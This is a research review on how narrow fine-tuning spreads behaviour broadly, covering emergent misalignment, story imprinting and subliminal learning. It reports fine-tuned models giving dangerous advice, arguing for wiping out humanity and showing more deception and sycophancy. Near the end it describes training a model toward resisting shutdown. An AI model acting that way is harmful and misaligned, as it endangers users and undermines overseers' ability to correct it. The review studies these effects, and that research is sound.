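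Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola reported in 2026 that many small random changes to a large pretrained model's weights make it better at some task, and they called the region around those weights a neural thicket. Gröger and colleagues repeated their procedure with 18 models on school mathematics problems. They made 300 random changes to each model, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of problems, and tested those 20 on new problems. In 12 of the 18 models, at least one of the 20 changes still helped. On average, a fifth of them did.

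This is good evidence that little new information was needed. Choosing one change out of 300 provides at most about eight bits, far too few to describe how to do arithmetic, so almost everything that makes the improved model work must come from the original weights. But the search may have found changes that mainly corrected the answers' format or stopped the model from repeating itself, as in Wang's experiments.

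Gröger and colleagues suggest that random search succeeds when a wide range of changes would produce the behaviour. To measure this range, they varied the size and direction of shifts they had trained for the nine behaviours. A typical shift kept at least 90% of its effect when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained size, or when rotated by up to 34 degrees.

Random search never found a helpful change for the behaviours with the narrowest ranges, while it succeeded in 17% of cases for the quarter with the widest ranges. The explanation is plausible, but models also performed the wide-range behaviours better after training. Some behaviours may simply be easier, which would make them both more robust to changes in the shift and easier to find at random.

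Features that pretraining has made easy to reuse, as in the theory of diagonal networks, may partly explain why such a small change is enough. But a suitable direction can be hard to find without training. Gröger and colleagues tried three standard methods that calculate a constant shift from the model's activity on examples. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the model followed the desired behaviour, the best method scored 0.17, compared with 0.68 for a trained shift. A model can therefore have an ability even if simple attempts to bring it out fail.

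### Whether a constant shift proves that the ability was already there

Gröger and colleagues conclude that adaptation mainly selects abilities the base model already has. Their results on the 17 tasks support this less clearly than the 85% suggests. The shared part is enough to produce most of the gain, but removing it still left 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the shared part. The 85% and 61% add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate shares of the gain. The case is stronger for traits, where removing the shared part left only 33%.

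The tasks may also need little new learning. They all have labelled answers, and part of the improvement could come from choosing the expected label more reliably, which a constant shift is well suited to do. Good results on such tasks don't show how well a shift could reproduce the gains from months of training on difficult mathematics or programming.

The arbitrary maps are a more direct problem for the elicitation account. Nothing in pretraining determines the key to an arbitrary letter substitution, so the model had to learn it from the training examples. A shift adapter learned these maps as well as LoRA did, which shows that a constant shift can store new information. Even a small shift adapter has enough capacity for this, since it has tens of thousands of trainable parameters and an arbitrary substitution of 26 letters takes only about 88 bits to describe.

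Gröger and colleagues reply that only the key is new and that the base model could already use one. This is reasonable, since the stored table produced nothing on its own. But it weakens their rule for telling a new ability from an existing one. Under that rule, an ability was already present if a constant shift works on inputs outside the training data. A key learned from some words also works on other words that begin with the same letters, so a newly learned cipher could pass this test.

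The difference between the key and the ability to use it also affects how many examples a model needs. One example can be enough to indicate a behaviour the model already has, such as finishing its answers or writing in French. To learn the cipher's key, the model has to see almost every letter at least once, because the replacements for some letters don't determine the rest.

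## Narrow training examples that change behaviour broadly

Brief training can also bring out behaviour that its examples never contained. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports.

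The size of the effect depends heavily on the test questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight questions they selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't be the cause. In most of these experiments, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. Researchers usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence.

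The training examples are ambiguous in the same way as the twelve reviews. If they are all harmful answers to medical questions, they fit both "give harmful advice about medicine" and "give harmful advice". Helpful answers on other subjects would distinguish the two rules, but the data include none. Why, then, does the model learn a general trait instead of the narrow rule?

One explanation is that the model already represents a general trait, such as recklessness, which helps it predict what different speakers will say. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthens this trait, which then affects the model's answers on every subject. If so, researchers should be able to find the trait in the model before fine-tuning, and different kinds of harmful examples should strengthen the same trait.

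A general rule may also be easier to learn than a conditional one. To be harmful only about medicine, the model has to recognise the subject and adjust its behaviour. A general rule needs only the same change everywhere, like the constant-shift adapters that worked on many tasks. If so, harmless habits should spread too, and training should rarely end at a narrow rule unless the data favour it.

Finally, the effect may partly be an artefact of the data or the scoring. If so, it should shrink when researchers match the length and format of the examples, ask different questions or account for any loss of competence caused by training. These explanations can all be partly true, since an existing trait could make the general rule easy to learn.

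### The search for a narrow solution

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find a narrow solution by changing how the model was trained. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different schedules for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Some schedules lowered it gradually, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for a run that had learned the financial advice better than another run but also behaved better on other questions.

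The largest such difference in behaviour was 16 to 17 points out of 100, measured on 24 questions. On sets of 200 to 320 questions it was about 1.5 to 4 points, so the larger figure was probably due to chance. In general, the better a run fitted the harmful examples, the worse the model behaved elsewhere.

This suggests that ordinary training favours the general rule, but it doesn't show that no good narrow solution exists. All the runs used the same data, and nothing in the training rewarded good advice on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who measured efficiency and stability and found the general solution easier to reach than the narrow one.

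### Why some questions are affected more than others

A model fine-tuned on harmful examples behaves worse on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues predicted its score on each question from the model's internal activity on that question before the harmful training. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. The method worked even with activity from the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. How badly a model behaves on a question therefore depends partly on how it represented that question before fine-tuning. It also depends on the training examples, because different harmful data sets gave the same model different patterns of scores.

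Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose that harmfulness spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training examples. They averaged the original model's activity over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 other prompts was from this average:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 if a prompt's activity points in the same direction as the average and 1 if the two are at right angles. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, meaning that prompts closer to the average tended to get more harmful answers. For the original models it was only −0.07, so this pattern was largely absent before the training.

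The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the random variation. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For every training set except insecure code, the nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, so distance may partly measure how much room a prompt leaves for a harmful answer.

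They also changed the format of the training examples while keeping the content. In one data set, the model says that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos, and in the code version it writes a function that returns this statement. The code versions of the data sets caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the versions written as advice or chat. The test questions were ordinary chat questions, so we would expect this result if the effect weakens as the test questions become less similar to the training examples.

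### A trait that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for a general trait in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. Nadaf did this for four subjects, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

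When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any harmful training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. So the model contained something that could make it broadly harmful, but removing the directions also prevented it from learning the narrow harmful behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that learning from these examples required the directions, but it doesn't explain why the model generalised so widely.

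Nadaf's evidence on the role of intent is also mixed. In the first training step, insecure code pushed the model more towards misaligned answers than the same code presented as educational. But the difference was about 7% of the push they shared, and ordinary chat data pushed more strongly in that direction than insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers more often (4.5% to 8.0% of the time) than those trained on insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found.

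Spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than expected from combining the effects of training on each subject separately. This fits the odds formula, because bad financial advice is evidence against the rule "be harmful only about medicine".

Different kinds of harmful training data can change a model's activity in different directions, which suggests that they don't all strengthen a single trait. Li and colleagues found that the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

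They also gave models an evil persona through an instruction, and the harmfulness of the answers was then unrelated to how far the prompt was from the training data. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch a model to an evil persona. The result is good evidence against a complete switch, but fine-tuning could still strengthen part of a persona and affect prompts more when they resemble the training examples.

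### Answer length, test questions and benign controls

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice reproduced emergent misalignment. Training on only 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it, and the model stayed aligned when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, a second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

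According to the paper's abstract, the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, though the results section mainly describes the return of misalignment. Rao and colleagues call the phenomenon brittle. Their experiment shows that answer length can change how quickly safe examples seem to reverse the effect and how permanent the reversal seems. It doesn't show that length causes the effect itself, and it covers only one model.

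Domingues and colleagues tested the scoring more broadly. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets, then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items:

- abusive content
- hostility to humans
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination (making up facts)
- sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)

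They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. To compare behaviours that were rare before training with ones that were already common, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

If deception rises from 60% to 76% of answers, the shift is 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. The table gives averages over the data sets for five of the eight models:

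| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 point |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 points |

The control models hardly changed, so the shifts came from the harmful answers, not from the prompts alone. Loss of competence may explain part of Ministral's score, but Llama and Qwen3-8B shifted substantially with little or no loss. The LoRA updates may have affected too little of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, so its result doesn't necessarily mean that it resists harmful training.

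Zhang and colleagues got a less clear result when they fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. Even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. Some of the measured misalignment may therefore come from fine-tuning on unfamiliar material, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

A single misalignment rate can also miss changes in particular behaviours. After training on insecure code, the eight models in Domingues and colleagues' experiment gave no misaligned answers on average to Betley's eight questions, yet discrimination had shifted by 0.18. When two fine-tuned models had the same rate on those questions, the largest difference between them on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 from resampling the test items for the same model. These differences are hard to explain with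 one trait that raises every kind of misbehaviour together. However, the researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be random variation between training runs.

### Traits absorbed from story characters

In emergent misalignment, the model itself behaves harmfully in the training examples. *Story Imprinting* (2026) studies a model that only writes stories about people who behave that way. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude, and the adviser responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. In the other 5,900, both stay polite and the advice is good.

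They then tested the model in ordinary conversations on new topics. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on the polite stories. It gave no harmful advice when the user stayed polite. In one conversation, a model trained on such stories first gave safe advice about a circuit breaker that kept tripping, then, after an insult, recommended bypassing it.

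The examples support a narrower rule, "advisers in stories give harmful advice when insulted", because no example shows the assistant itself being insulted. The model dropped the condition about stories but kept the one about insults. The data can explain this difference, because the polite stories show what happens without an insult, but no example shows what should happen outside a story.

The model can also pick up preferences that no character states. In another experiment, the advisers in the stories always gave good help with spreadsheets, but their body language suggested pleasure or reluctance. The researchers asked Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories in which advisers seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories in which advisers seemed to dislike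 them. The preference extended to logic puzzles, which didn't appear in the stories.

The researchers gave two types of character different habits to find out which type influences the assistant more. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Instructing the assistant to be dismissive made the dismissive characters' habit the more common one, so the model had learned both habits and linked each to a type of character.

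Similar experiments with GPT-4.1 compared advisers linked to famous universities, such as Yale, with advisers linked to less prestigious ones. Only the university's name differed. The assistant adopted the first group's habits 49.6% of the time and the second group's 21.7%. Results on moral views were less clear. When the researchers assigned the universities at random, training still raised the model's preference for charities that help future generations from 16.3% to 69.2%. Most of that shift came from the stories in general, so a randomly assigned comparison group was necessary.

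These results complicate the persona selection model (Marks et al., 2026), which holds that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and later training selects one of them as the assistant. Under this theory, harmful answers by the assistant are evidence about which character it is, but stories about other people are not. A habit of mentioning bees is also unlikely to belong to any character from pretraining. *Story Imprinting* instead proposes that a model carries a response over from one situation to another if it represents the two similarly. How far this applies to ordinary training is uncertain. In a base model, the habits transferred much less when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining.

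### Preferences passed on through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a preference passes from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned a "teacher" model to prefer an animal, then used it to generate lists of numbers. They trained a "student" model on these lists and measured how much more likely it became to name that animal as its favourite. They trained control students on lists from a model without the preference.

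Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found it only when teacher and student started from the same model. They explained that the same weights produce both the numbers and the preference, so if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, training it to produce the teacher's numbers also moves it partly towards the teacher's preference. In a student with different starting weights, producing those numbers may require unrelated changes.

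Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia and OLMo models, whose starting weights and pretraining data they could vary. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase among those students only:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
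| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, far more students exceeded the controls than chance would explain. Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting model, but it is much stronger with one. The median increases exclude the less successful students, so typical transfer between different models was weaker than these figures. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

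Part of the signal is how often each number appears. The researchers took lists from an ordinary model and replaced the numbers with random ones, matching how often each number appeared in the biased teacher's lists. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer between copies of the same model with Pythia, but only 5% to 36% with OLMo, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more in OLMo.

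Students can also learn directly from a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. When they did, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Students that shared their teacher's starting model had no consistent advantage in tests that varied the starting weights and pretraining data. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers excluded animal names from this training signal. Even in text that doesn't mention animals, a teacher's preference can show up as slightly higher probabilities for animal names.

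These experiments show that narrow training can have wide effects even when the examples contain no recognisable trait. A student model doesn't need to prefer owls to write a list of numbers, but the weight changes that fit the list can also affect its preferences. In priming, learning a single surprising text also changes unrelated answers.

### Training on reasons as well as examples

Developers often want a behaviour to spread further than it does. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems whose final answers were in boxes. They then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts and technical problems, and counted how often it used a box:

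| Training examples | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With a neutral sentence added | 62.5% |
| With the reason "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| With the reason, but no training on the box itself | 97.4% |

Without the added sentences, the model mostly learned the narrow rule. This result counts against the idea that a general rule is always easier to learn than a conditional one. The likely explanation is that the model already strongly associated boxes with mathematics, because boxed answers in pretraining data are common for mathematics problems and rare elsewhere.

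The reason made the general rule explicit, but its meaning can't explain the whole improvement. The neutral sentence said only that the question came from a larger set of problems. Other irrelevant sentences produced boxes in 21.5% or more of answers. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this, but they found that starting an answer with the stated reason made a box more likely. The model may have learned to write the added sentence in answers on any subject, then continued as it had in training.

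They also tested two more complex behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, concern for animals and resistance to being shut down. Both were stronger after training on answers with more explicit reasons than after training on answers with those reasons replaced. But the comparison answers made the same practical recommendations with other arguments. For example, one argument for keeping the model running was that replacing it would disrupt work. The tests therefore compare kinds of reasons and don't show the effect of examples without any reasons.

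Training on reasons written by GPT-4.1 produced stronger behaviour than training on reasons the student model wrote itself, but it lowered the student's accuracy more on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. In a separate experiment with a larger model, mixing in the student's own answers to unrelated questions prevented most of this kind of loss.

### Which results separate the explanations

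The existing-trait explanation fits Nadaf's experiment best, since adding a few directions made a model harmful without any harmful training. It cannot explain the bee and crow habits, because those were new. However, the model could already represent helpful and dismissive characters, and this determined when each new habit appeared. Pretraining can therefore determine how widely a behaviour spreads even if the model learned the behaviour later.

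The idea that models learn the simpler rule also explains new habits, but it has to allow for what pretraining has already linked together. Models dropped the condition "only in stories" and largely kept the condition "only in mathematics". Li and colleagues found that the behaviour declined gradually with distance from the training subject. A fully general rule would apply equally everywhere and a narrow one would stop at the edge of its subject, so neither explains this decline. It would occur if models carried over behaviour according to similarity.

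Disambiguating examples could show how much an existing trait strengthens a model's preference for a general rule. Researchers could train one model to give harmful medical advice and another to end its medical answers in French, then add normal answers on other subjects until each behaviour was confined to medicine. If the models prefer the general rule only because it has no condition, both should need similar numbers of normal answers. If the harmful model needs many more, an existing trait is probably contributing.

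Artefacts explain the size of the effect better than its existence. Changing the format halved the effect and changing the questions could hide it, but Domingues and colleagues' benign controls stayed close to zero. Subliminal learning is another possible cause, because language models wrote most of the harmful data sets and may have passed on traits that readers can't see in the text. But people wrote the chemistry answers, and the worst-rated ones still caused more misalignment than the best-rated ones, so hidden signals from other models can't be the only cause.
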